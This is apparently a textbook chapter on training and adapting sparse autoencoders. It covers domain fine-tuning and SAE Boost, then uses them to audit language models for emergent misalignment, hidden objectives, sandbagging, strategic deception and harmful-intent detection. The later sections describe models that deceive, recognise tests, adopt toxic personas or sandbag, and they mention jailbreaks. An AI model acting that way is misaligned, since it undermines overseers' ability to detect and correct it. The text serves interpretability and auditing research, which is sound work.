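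Suppose a batch has two examples, a common one with a loss of 1 and a rare one with a loss of 3. Each example's influence on the next training step is proportional to exp(t · Lᵢ):

| t | Tilted loss | Weight of the common example | Weight of the rare example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 12% | 88% |
| 10 | 2.93 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Muhamed and colleagues used much stronger tilts, with t at 500 or a billion. At 500, a token whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight. At a billion, the token with the highest loss in each batch gets almost all the weight, so 1,000 steps would train the autoencoder mainly on about 1,000 tokens.

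The worst token need not involve a rare concept. Unless the pipeline filters out high-norm activations, they will often have the largest losses, and a tilted loss would give them even more weight. Typing errors and corrupted text could have the same effect.

The reported results are still encouraging. SAEs fine-tuned with the tilt covered more rare physics tokens than those fine-tuned on the same text without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also predicted the tilted SAEs' latent activity more accurately from written explanations. Without the tilt, fine-tuning on physics text made latents no easier to explain than the baseline's, which fits the textbook finding that fine-tuning mostly preserves the old latents.

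A tilted loss tends to produce broader latents. Muhamed and colleagues compared a tilted SAE with an ordinary one, each with 64 latents and trained on children's stories. The tilted SAE had a lower maximum error, a slightly higher average error, and directions that were more spread out. They argue that broad latents suit detection, where missing a rare concept is a serious error, while ordinary training suits precise edits to a model. The tilted physics SAEs matched the ordinary ones' effect on predictions at L0 values of about 85 to 100 and did worse outside that range.

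### Removing gender from a job classifier

The most concrete result for Specialized SAEs comes from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia 70M, a very small model, to tell professors from nurses. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

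A method called SHIFT tries to repair such a classifier by finding the latents that influence its decision and switching off those unrelated to the task. A person usually judges which latents are unrelated. Muhamed and colleagues instead removed the latents with the most influence on gender predictions in the balanced data, varying the number removed from 1 to 200. This selection uses labels that SHIFT is supposed to do without, so the results show what the dictionary makes possible more than what an auditor would achieve.

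For the Specialized SAEs, they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens from the Pile and fine-tuned the general SAEs at every layer. The last column gives accuracy on whichever of the four groups did worst:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| General SAEs | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Specialized SAEs | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
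| General SAEs, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized SAEs, classifier retrained | 93.4% | 51.9% | 89.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Specialized SAEs raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points when Muhamed and colleagues removed the latents without retraining the classifier, but by only half a point when they retrained it afterward. Retraining adjusts only a linear classifier, so it takes little compute, and anyone who can do it gains almost nothing from the specialized dictionary in this test.

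The comparison also lacks the control used for physics. The Specialized SAEs were trained on 8 million more tokens than the general ones, so some of the 12.5 points could come from extra training on any text. The same problem affects a second test, in which Muhamed and colleagues kept only the first eighth of each general SAE's latents. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%, and fine-tuning on the retrieved text raised it to 78.8%. An SAE that has just lost seven eighths of its latents would probably also improve a lot with further training on ordinary text.

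Later work casts doubt on this kind of test as a measure of SAE quality. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic score, and *SAEBench* includes a version that uses Bias in Bios and a set of Amazon reviews:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

Applied to the profession accuracies above, this gives 0.86 for the general SAEs and 0.91 for the specialized ones.

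Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found several faults in the score. As SAEs trained for longer, their scores fell when the evaluation removed 500 latents, and two of four SAEs' scores fell when it removed 10. On artificial activations with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Among those 35, SAEs with truly better dictionaries tended to score higher when the test removed 10 latents, but lower when it removed 50 or more. Chanin recommends against using the score at all.

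The score is also noisy. For one Gemma Scope SAE, a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it reached about 0.03 with 10 latents removed, or 0.09 with 500. The 0.05 gap between the general and specialized SAEs lies between those thresholds, although the model and the method of choosing latents were different.

None of this changes the accuracies that Muhamed and colleagues measured, and their SAEs did help repair that classifier without retraining it. But Chanin's results make it risky to infer from this improvement that the specialized dictionary represents biographies more faithfully.

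### A second SAE for the first one's error

If a general SAE's error on domain text contains features the SAE missed, a second SAE could learn them directly. The earlier results on medical text support this, because a linear function could predict much of the general SAE's error. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* turns this idea into a method called SAE Boost.

The general SAE first reconstructs the activation x as x̂, leaving an error e. The second SAE receives the activation itself as input, but its target is the error:

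e = x − x̂

ê = D₂ σ(E₂x + b₂)

loss = ‖e − ê‖² + λ · S

Training changes only the second SAE's weights. To use the two together, a researcher adds their outputs:

x ≈ x̂ + ê

The second decoder has no constant vector, so when none of its latents is active, ê is zero and the general SAE's reconstruction is unchanged.

In the earlier sentence about watch repair, the general SAE's error was 1 along the clock direction and 3 along the escapement direction. The second SAE can therefore learn escapements without using another latent for clocks. But if the two errors always occur together, it may learn one latent for both. That latent's direction would have a cosine of 0.95 with the escapement direction, and part of it would correct the clock latent while the rest represented escapements.

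The main experiments used a second SAE with 1,024 latents, about five of them active per token, and a billion training tokens from each domain. The general SAEs used about 50 latents per token. One was a new SAE for Qwen2.5 7B, trained on educational web pages, and the other came from Llama Scope. The table gives explained variance before and after adding the second SAE, with L0 in brackets:

| Domain | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
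|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% (47) → 71.6% (52) | 55.1% (52) → 70.2% (57) |
| Russian | 45.5% (57) → 72.5% (62) | 65.7% (54) → 71.3% (59) |
| UN debates | 69.3% (56) → 77.4% (61) | 66.8% (55) → 75.6% (60) |

The gain depends heavily on how badly the general SAE did beforehand. On Russian, the Qwen SAE gained 27 points and the Llama SAE less than 6, but they ended up close together. Similarly, across seven languages on Qwen, explained variance started between 35% for Japanese and 57% for Dutch, and finished between 70% and 75%.

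The 1,024 latents seem too few to cover the concepts in Japanese text well enough to raise the score by 35 points. A few of them may instead be active on nearly every Japanese token and correct errors common to the whole language. Counting how often each latent is active would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

### The methods on the same text

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* also tested the other methods on the Qwen SAE, with a billion tokens per domain and 1,024 added latents wherever the method adds any:

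| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.3% (56) | 57.1% (47) | 45.5% (57) | 71.9% (50) |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.0% (50) | 83.7% (50) | 82.9% (50) | 44.8–51.7% (66–95) |
| Extension | 77.4% (64) | 72.6% (56) | 74.1% (71) | 70.8–71.6% (52) |
| Stitching | 70.3% (57) | 59.0% (49) | 50.5% (60) | 70.2–71.9% (50) |
| SAE Boost | 77.4% (61) | 71.6% (52) | 72.5% (62) | 71.9% (50) |

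Full fine-tuning gave by far the best reconstruction of the domain text but worsened reconstruction of other text the most. After fine-tuning on UN debates, the autoencoder explained 85.0% of the variance on the debates but only 51.5% on general text, down from 71.9%.

SAE Boost captured between about half and three quarters of fine-tuning's gain on each domain. Allowing more active latents did not close the gap. With k raised from 5 to 50, SAE Boost explained 79.8% of the variance on UN debates at an L0 of 106, while fine-tuning explained 85.0% at an L0 of 50. Fine-tuning can adjust every existing latent, and much of its gain may come from better strengths and thresholds for features the dictionary already had. If so, a general SAE's error on domain text overstates how many domain features it lacks.

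Extension and SAE Boost are more alike than their names suggest. If the old latents stay fixed, extending a ReLU SAE minimises this reconstruction error:

‖x − (x̂ + D_new f_new)‖² = ‖e − D_new f_new‖²

The right-hand side is the error that SAE Boost minimises, and the penalty on the old latents is a constant. The real difference arises in designs such as BatchTopK, where old and new latents compete for a limited number of active slots. A chemistry latent that responds weakly to an ordinary web page can displace a general latent that was useful there. SAE Boost gives the new latents separate slots.

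This probably explains why extension lost up to one percentage point of explained variance on general text. On the domains, it scored as well as SAE Boost or slightly better, but it used three to nine more latents per token. If both used the same number, they might be nearly tied, and the comparison doesn't report results from several seeds. SAE Boost had a clearer advantage with several domains at once. With all three second SAEs attached, explained variance on general text was still above 71%, and SAE Boost used 66 latents per token on Russian. An SAE extended for all three domains fell to about 70% on general text and used 81 latents per token on Russian.

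Stitching performed badly. An earlier version of the technique copied latents that represent something new from a larger SAE into a smaller one, but here the latents came from a fine-tuned copy of the same SAE. If fine-tuning spreads its improvement over the whole dictionary, as the textbook experiment suggests, copying the 1,024 most changed latents transfers only part of it. A copied latent may also duplicate its original. For example, if a feature has strength 5 and the old clock latent and its adjusted copy are both active at 4, the reconstruction is 8 and the error grows from 1 to 3.

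### Why fine-tuning forgets, and how to limit it

Training on UN debates has no obvious way to harm latents for cooking or football. In a ReLU or TopK SAE, a latent that is never active on the new text gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so in principle it keeps its direction. The damage must come from something the two kinds of text share, such as latents active on both, the constant vectors, or the threshold that decides which latents count as active. Methods that revive dead latents can also reassign latents that are never active on the new text.

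The SAEs fine-tuned on one domain reconstructed general text poorly, even though they used 66 to 95 latents per token on it, compared with 50 on their own domain. This difference in L0 suggests that the thresholds contribute to the loss in reconstruction quality. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* set the thresholds on each SAE's training text. Resetting them on general text would show how much of the loss is permanent.

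A more common remedy is to mix general text into the fine-tuning data. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama Scope SAE with 131,072 latents on 654 million tokens, half about safety and half general. Explained variance rose from 73.0% to 84.3% on safety text and from 75.6% to 76.0% on general text. L0 stayed close to 50 on both. The 11.3-point gain on safety text is smaller than the 15.7 points that full fine-tuning achieved on UN debates, but it came with no loss on general text.

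But average scores can miss another kind of forgetting, in which latents change direction. The mean cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction before and after training was only 0.73, barely above the usual threshold for a match. A latent's old label may therefore no longer apply, and the study used a language model to relabel the whole dictionary. There was no control that continued training on general text alone, so it is unclear how much of this rotation the safety text caused.

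Rotation also makes it hard to count new latents. The study lists 11,776 latents that it classed as safety-related only after the adaptation, including ones for stalking and for "layering" in money laundering. But the total number of safety-related latents grew by only 4,339, so about 7,400 others must have lost that classification. Some concepts may have moved to a different latent. For example, one of the 11,776 responds to the word "self-harm", but the original SAE already had a latent labelled as references to self-harm and suicide.

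The study used both SAEs to choose examples for training chat models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The adapted SAE reconstructed safety text better but did not consistently improve the results. With it, a combined score for the two goals rose by 0.9 points for a Qwen model and fell by 2.9 for a Llama model.

Researchers can avoid relabelling latents by freezing the encoder. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) does this for image generators. It trains only the decoder, using a small amount of new data and optionally some of the old. Each latent is still active on exactly the same activations as before, so its top examples remain valid. This method can improve how well the dictionary reconstructs a domain, but no latent can start to detect a concept it previously missed.

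### How much text, and how new the latents are

SAE Boost is aimed at rare subjects, but it needs a lot of text. A second SAE trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower explained variance on general text by up to 31%, presumably because its latents were not yet specific to the domain. After 200 million tokens, the reduction was below 1%. If we had only 2 million tokens about watchmaking, we would have to train on the same text 100 times to reach 200 million, and the second SAE might learn that text's quirks. Retrieving similar text first, as Muhamed and colleagues did, could help.

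The textbook experiment produced useful latents from at most 10 million tokens per subject, so the larger figure may be necessary only if the second SAE must also run on general text. A researcher who studies only watchmaking can attach the second SAE for watchmaking text and remove it for everything else. With fine-tuning, the researcher can switch like this only by keeping both the original and the fine-tuned SAE in full.

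SAE Boost's latents were also less similar to the original dictionary than those from extension or stitching. For a latent about oxygen in chemistry, the three nearest general latents were about numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. However, this was one of five selected examples. Another, a latent for energy values in chemistry, was closest to a general latent for chemical reactions.

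A low cosine similarity is weak evidence that a concept is new. Even SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds have many latents that don't match. Training on the error also pushes the second SAE away from directions that the first one reconstructs well, so the method itself produces some dissimilarity. A useful control would be to train a second SAE on the error from general text and measure how new its latents look by cosine similarity.

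The table combines the Qwen results with those from the textbook and safety experiments:

| Method | Training text in these tests | Change on general text | Change in L0 on the domain | Similarity to the original latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, domain text only | 1 million to 1 billion tokens | −20 to −27 points after 1 billion | −7 to +3 | Nearly identical after 10 million or fewer |
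| Full fine-tuning, half general text | 654 million | +0.4 points | About −4 | Mean cosine of 0.73 |
| Extension | 1 billion | −0.3 to −1.1 points | +8 to +14 | Higher than for SAE Boost |
| Stitching | 1 billion | 0 to −1.7 points | +1 to +3 | Higher than for SAE Boost |
| Second SAE on the error | 1 million to 1 billion | 0 to −0.2 points after 1 billion | +5 | Lowest |

### Whether adapted latents are more useful

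Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested adapted dictionaries on a practical task. They wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions a person could inspect. They fine-tuned Gemma Scope SAEs at four layers of Gemma 2 2B on a large collection of human and AI writing, then trained a simple classifier on the latents. Some versions could use only latents whose written descriptions predicted their activity well:

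| Measure | Original SAEs | Fine-tuned SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Well-described latents, out of 65,536 | 33,624 | 43,480 |
| F1 on a separate test set, all latents | 88.9 | 92.2 |
| F1 on a separate test set, well-described latents only | 80.9 | 92.2 |
| AI text caught in the RAID benchmark, all latents | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| AI text caught in the RAID benchmark, well-described latents only | 78.6% | 84.4% |

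The RAID figures are measured at a 5% false-alarm rate on human texts. Fine-tuning helped on one test and slightly hurt on the other when the classifier could use every latent, but it helped on both when the classifier was limited to latents that a person could understand. The adapted dictionary may therefore have added little information overall but made the relevant information easier to read.

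The most predictive latent in the fine-tuned SAEs was active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", while the most predictive latents in the original SAEs included ones for HTML and software licences, which are better evidence of where a text came from than of who wrote it.

Dugan and colleagues scored the descriptions on the same kind of text they used for fine-tuning, which favours the adapted SAEs, and they had no version fine-tuned on general text for the same number of steps. Another of their results is a further reason not to choose an adaptation by its reconstruction score. When they fine-tuned Gemma as a detector and adapted the SAEs to the changed model, the SAEs left only about 3% to 5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% to 15% for the SAEs adapted to the original model. Yet the classifier's F1 on the separate test set fell to about 75, close to that of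 the fine-tuned Gemma detector.

Fine-tuning Gemma Scope SAEs also requires undoing a step in their release. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on rescaled activations, then built the scaling factor into the published weights without changing what the SAEs compute. Resuming training on raw activations with the original settings shifts the balance toward accuracy and away from sparsity. If a typical activation has a norm of 100, the squared error becomes 10,000 times larger while the penalty on active latents stays the same, so the penalty has almost no effect. Dugan and colleagues estimated a new factor for each layer from the average squared norm of activations on their own text and rescaled the weights before training.

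## Safety-relevant training data for auditing models

An auditor looks for faults that a model's ordinary outputs may not reveal, such as deception, a hidden goal or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Ordinary text has few examples of these faults. Novels and crime reports contain plenty of lying, but an SAE trained on them mostly gets activations from a model reading about liars. Those activations may differ from the ones a chatbot produces while misleading a user, and web pages contain almost no examples of chatbots doing this. The refusal experiment found a similar gap between mentions of harm and requests for help with it.

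Auditors can oversample text about a suspected fault when training the autoencoder. This works best for dangerous knowledge, because the auditor can name the subject. An auditor looking for a hidden goal may not know what text to add, because they may not know what the goal is or which prompts would bring it out.

### Bioweapons text for Claude 3 Sonnet

In September 2024, Anthropic reported searching for latents specific to bioweapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the SAE with 34 million latents had few. The most relevant concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE training mixture. Afterwards, the most useful latent for recognising harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to the dispersal of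 viral particles.

This is what the frequency argument predicts, but Anthropic presented it as a preliminary result. Although the added text made the best latents more specific, we can't tell what the rest of the dictionary lost. Anthropic also did not report how many related latents the SAE had before or after adding the text, or how much of the mixture was synthetic.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, tested whether latents like these help to detect harmful prompts. For both an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, they trained one linear classifier on latent strengths and another on the model's raw activations, using synthetic prompts about biology. The SAEs' training mixtures oversampled biology text. The test prompts came from several synthetic sets and one set called "human".

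On the synthetic prompts, the latents did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better, as long as the researchers used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. On the human set, the raw activations did slightly better for Sonnet. The latents had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64. On those prompts, the latent classifier ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 96% of the time, compared with 90% for raw activations. The SAE in that test had trained on a mixture that was 90% biology data.

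Oversampling biology text improved the latent classifier on every test set except the one written by people, whose requests a detector has to handle in practice. We would expect this pattern if some of the new latents captured the style of synthetic prompts rather than their danger. Bricken and colleagues suggest that overfitting may also explain the weaker results on the human set, because taking each latent's highest strength across a prompt gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents.

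In the synthetic training data, instructions about academic formatting happened to be more common in harmless prompts, so the classifier trained on latents treated a latent that was active on those instructions as a sign of harmlessness. When the researchers added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both this classifier and one trained on raw activations labeled almost all of them harmless. The latents made this weakness much easier to find than the raw activations did.

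A classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as the one trained on its latents. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the L1 penalty makes every latent activate too weakly, which leaves a little of each feature in the error. If they are wrong, the dictionary missed much of what the model computes about harmful prompts, even though it was trained on extra biology text. They consider raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters more than interpretability.

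Kantamneni and colleagues later found that simple methods without an SAE could match SAEs at spotting misleading patterns in a dataset and at classification using many tokens at once. SAEs had appeared to have an advantage in both tasks, so this finding further weakened the case for latents.

### Persona latents and misaligned text

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. Several groups have used SAEs to find out what changes inside the model, and the groups trained their SAEs on quite different text.

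In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They took the activations from the base version of GPT-4o because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. They then ran the SAE on the chat version before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose.

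The most important latent, called the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask a chatbot to adopt a persona. The rise in its activity separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

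A general dictionary was therefore enough for this audit. Under the rule from the Claude SAEs, a dictionary of this size has an even chance of learning a concept that appears about once per 2 million tokens, and villains' speech is surely more common than that. Wang and colleagues did not compare SAEs trained on different text, so one trained on chat data might have revealed more.

They also explain why this audit was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that elicited it, and were comparing models before and after a short period of fine-tuning. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts, the toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still in the top 100. But to confirm that a latent caused the misbehaviour, they still had to know what misbehaviour to measure.

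A smaller replication in 2025 used the chat versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Its SAEs had 131,072 latents and were trained on 500 million activations. About 70% of these came from the Pile, 30% from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.5% from misaligned text (insecure code and bad medical advice). The replication also found latents for evil personas, manipulation and sarcasm that became more active after fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

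The researchers then trained three more SAEs for one layer of Llama, using other data mixtures. In this preliminary comparison, SAEs trained with pretraining text yielded substantially fewer latents related to misalignment than those trained with chat text. The method probably favoured chat text because it measured activations at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, a position that ordinary web text doesn't contain. The result agrees with the refusal experiment, but it concerns the value of chat text and doesn't show what the 0.5% of misaligned text contributed.

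*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that question. It used existing SAEs to study four chat models. The SAEs for Llama and Qwen were the ones trained with 0.5% misaligned text. Those for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B came from Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, whose developers had not deliberately added misaligned text. In all four models, the latents whose activation rose most after misaligned fine-tuning included ones for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play.

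They picked about 30 promising latents per model and strengthened each one in a well-behaved version of the model. They recorded the highest share of misaligned answers each latent could produce while at most 10% of answers were incoherent. For three of the models, they compared the average with that of 50 latents picked at random from the 200 that had risen most:

| Model | Misaligned text in the SAE's mixture | Chosen latents | Random latents |
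|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | About 0.5% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | About 0.5% | 3.28% | 0.20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None added | 4.63% | 0.06% |

The strongest single latent came from Gemma Scope 2. It responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" version of itself, and strengthening it made 62% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad examples made at most 35% of answers misaligned in any of the four models. The models and SAE designs differ too much to conclude that the added text made the Llama and Qwen dictionaries worse. But the Gemma results show that an SAE can learn persona latents without misaligned text.

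### Audits before release

Developers have begun to use SAEs to check models before releasing them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an SAE trained on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model taken during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The description does not specify the text used to train the SAE.

Anthropic used this SAE to compare an early snapshot of Claude with the final model. On prompts designed to elicit misbehaviour, several of the ten latents whose activation rose most were about fake or fictional content. Together with other evidence, this suggested that Claude had become better at recognising tests. No latents related to deception or secrecy stood out. Anthropic took this as some evidence against strategic deception, but warned that these experiments were "far from airtight".

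The SAE's training text matters most for a negative result like this. Deception may not have increased during training, or the SAE may have had no latent that could show it. Anthropic checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable between snapshots, but these averages can stay stable even if the SAE is missing one rare feature. A better check would be to run the SAE on examples in which the model is known to deceive someone, such as a role-play with instructions to lie, and see whether any latent tracks the deception. If one does, and it did not rise between snapshots, that is stronger evidence that deception did not increase.

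According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on the later Claude Mythos Preview, that model's SAE had latents labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". That SAE also trained on a post-training snapshot. Such latents make a dictionary better suited to searching for concealment, although their labels alone don't show how reliably they detect it.

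In 2025, Anthropic also audited a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The auditors used SAEs among other tools to uncover it, but semantic search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning, was also a good baseline. If a search without an SAE can find the same clues, a successful SAE audit is weak evidence for any particular choice of SAE training text.

### A dictionary for known risks

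In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary mainly for safety work by training SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions and answers about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. They published explanations for 1,758 latents related to these topics but withheld the training text for privacy and safety reasons.

To choose among SAEs, they wrote 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a risky concept, and the other was as similar as possible without it. For each latent, they measured how often it was active on the first query but not on the second:

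score = number of pairs in which only the risky query activates the latent / number of pairs

A latent that is active on every query scores 0, even if it activates very strongly on the risky ones. The researchers counted the latents that scored above 0.25. This count predicted fairly well which SAEs would have the most safety-related latents.

The number of these latents varied greatly with k, even though the SAEs had the same width and the same kind of training text. These results are for the MLP output at layer 17:

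| k | Squared error | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had no safety-related latents. An SAE that uses 2,000 active latents to reconstruct an activation of 2,048 numbers hardly has to learn sparse features. An auditor who adds safety-relevant text to the training data but picks the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore end up with no safety-related latents.

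These comparisons varied the sparsity and location of the SAEs but not the subject of the training text, so they don't show how many of the 1,160 latents a general corpus would have produced. Weng and colleagues also asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and found three latents that closely tracked whether the model identified a site as adult content. The model identified onlyfans.com confidently, but the three latents were barely active, so someone monitoring only those latents would have concluded that the model didn't recognise the site.

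An auditor can name all four subjects in advance. Weng and colleagues leave for future work deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

### Google DeepMind's tests of harmful intent

The main evidence against relying on SAEs for safety monitoring comes from a 2025 Google DeepMind study. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAE latents could be used to detect that a user wanted help with something harmful. They expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the full activation, because the second classifier might pick up accidental patterns.

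The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and classifiers trained on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts quoted a dangerous request but asked only for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

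A linear probe on the activations ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 100% of the time on the familiar data and more than 99.9% of the time on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could separate even the training prompts well. A classifier with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected it to do better.

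Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs' training text was the problem, because Gemma Scope's SAEs for this chat model had not been trained on conversations. They trained new SAEs on real conversations and fine-tuned the existing ones on conversations. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

They also trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations to measure how much information the reconstruction lost. On unfamiliar prompts, this probe scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the real activations when the reconstructions came from the original SAEs, and 0.039 lower when they came from the fine-tuned SAEs. Chat data therefore recovered only about a fifth of the lost information. It seems to have helped more by concentrating what the SAE already captured about harmful intent in fewer latents.

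In another test, similar to Anthropic's oversampling experiment, Smith and colleagues added the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning mixture, repeating them different numbers of times. In some runs, they also reset a share of the latents to random values, in case the old latents had no room for new concepts. Neither change made a significant difference. If rarity had been the main reason for the missing latents, adding the prompts should have helped. The researchers warn that their setup may be too noisy to show small effects, and the fine-tuning was short.

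Harmful intent might not be a single feature in the model, in which case more training text about harmful requests would not produce the missing latent. A linear probe can combine hundreds of weak clues into one direction, whereas an SAE has to describe that direction with a few latents. Smith and colleagues also consider that the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some of them, but they do not determine which explanation is right.

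The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. A latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two training sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing patterns like this also improved the linear probe, so comparing the SAEs with the probe slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority because of these results and several other failures on practical tasks. Some researchers objected that the test was about classifiers rather than SAEs. They argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make a classifier with a few latents generalise better than a linear probe. They saw more promise in cases where no labelled data can isolate what an auditor cares about, and a person has to decide which latents to trust based on what they mean. Members of the team replied that detecting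 harmful intent is itself an important task, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. They still expected SAEs to help discover things nobody had thought to look for.

This defence of SAEs does not extend easily to oversampling. An auditor searching for an unknown fault doesn't have the labelled examples needed to train a linear probe, but an auditor with enough examples of a fault to oversample them can often train a probe on the same examples.

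### Separating the inserted text from the model

Suppose an auditor suspects a model of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The auditor makes text about sandbagging 1% of the SAE's training mixture and finds dozens of latents for it. These latents don't confirm the suspicion, because the same text could have produced them in any model able to understand it. In the sleeper-agent control described earlier, 1% of targeted text redirected latents even though the model had never learned the behaviour.

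The latents might follow the wording of the inserted text. They might also represent a genuine concept that the model learned from reading about sandbagging, just as a person can understand fraud without committing it. To separate these possibilities from the behaviour itself, the auditor needs a second model that is known not to sandbag and a second mixture without the targeted text. Suppose these are the numbers of latents that seem related to sandbagging:

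| SAE training text | Suspected model | Model known not to sandbag |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 3 | 2 |
| General text with 1% about sandbagging | 40 | 35 |

With only the suspected model and the targeted mixture, the auditor would report 40 latents. The other model has 35 with the same mixture, so nearly all of the 40 come from the text. With the general mixture, the suspected model has 3 latents and the other model has 2. That leaves (40 − 35) − (3 − 2), or 4, that depend on both the model and the targeted text. A difference of four latents could easily be noise, so each of the four conditions needs several seeds.

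Comparing how active latents are is more informative than counting them. The auditor can run one SAE on both models with the same prompts and look for latents that are much more active in the suspected model. The choice of comparison model affects the conclusion. In the 2025 replication, latents related to misalignment also became more active in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though less so than in the one fine-tuned on bad advice. An auditor who compared the misaligned model only with the original chat model would have attributed the whole increase to the bad advice.

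Synthetic text also needs a control for style. The auditor could have the same generator write an equal amount of harmless text on the same subject and in the same format, then train another SAE with that text in place of the dangerous examples. Latents that appear in both SAEs reflect the subject or the generator's style. Testing the remaining latents on prompts written by people would then show whether they are useful in practice, where the extra biology text failed to help Anthropic's classifier.

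Labelling can also create false discoveries, because a person or model looking for signs of deception will find some in almost any long list of latents. Auditors can counter this by mixing in randomly chosen latents without telling the labeller which they are. Vetter and colleagues used random latents in a similar way to test causal effects.

None of these controls shows whether targeted text helps auditors find a fault that nobody suspected. One test would be to train six models, each with a different hidden fault, and include text about five of the faults in an SAE's training mixture. Auditors who don't know the sixth fault would then examine the model that has it, and the experiment would repeat with each fault left out in turn. For comparison, other auditors would use SAEs trained on general text and ordinary conversations. If auditors found the omitted fault more often with the targeted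 mixtures, safety text would be useful even for unknown problems. If the mixtures helped only with the five faults they covered, oversampling would mainly be a way to look for known problems, and a linear probe would often be simpler.
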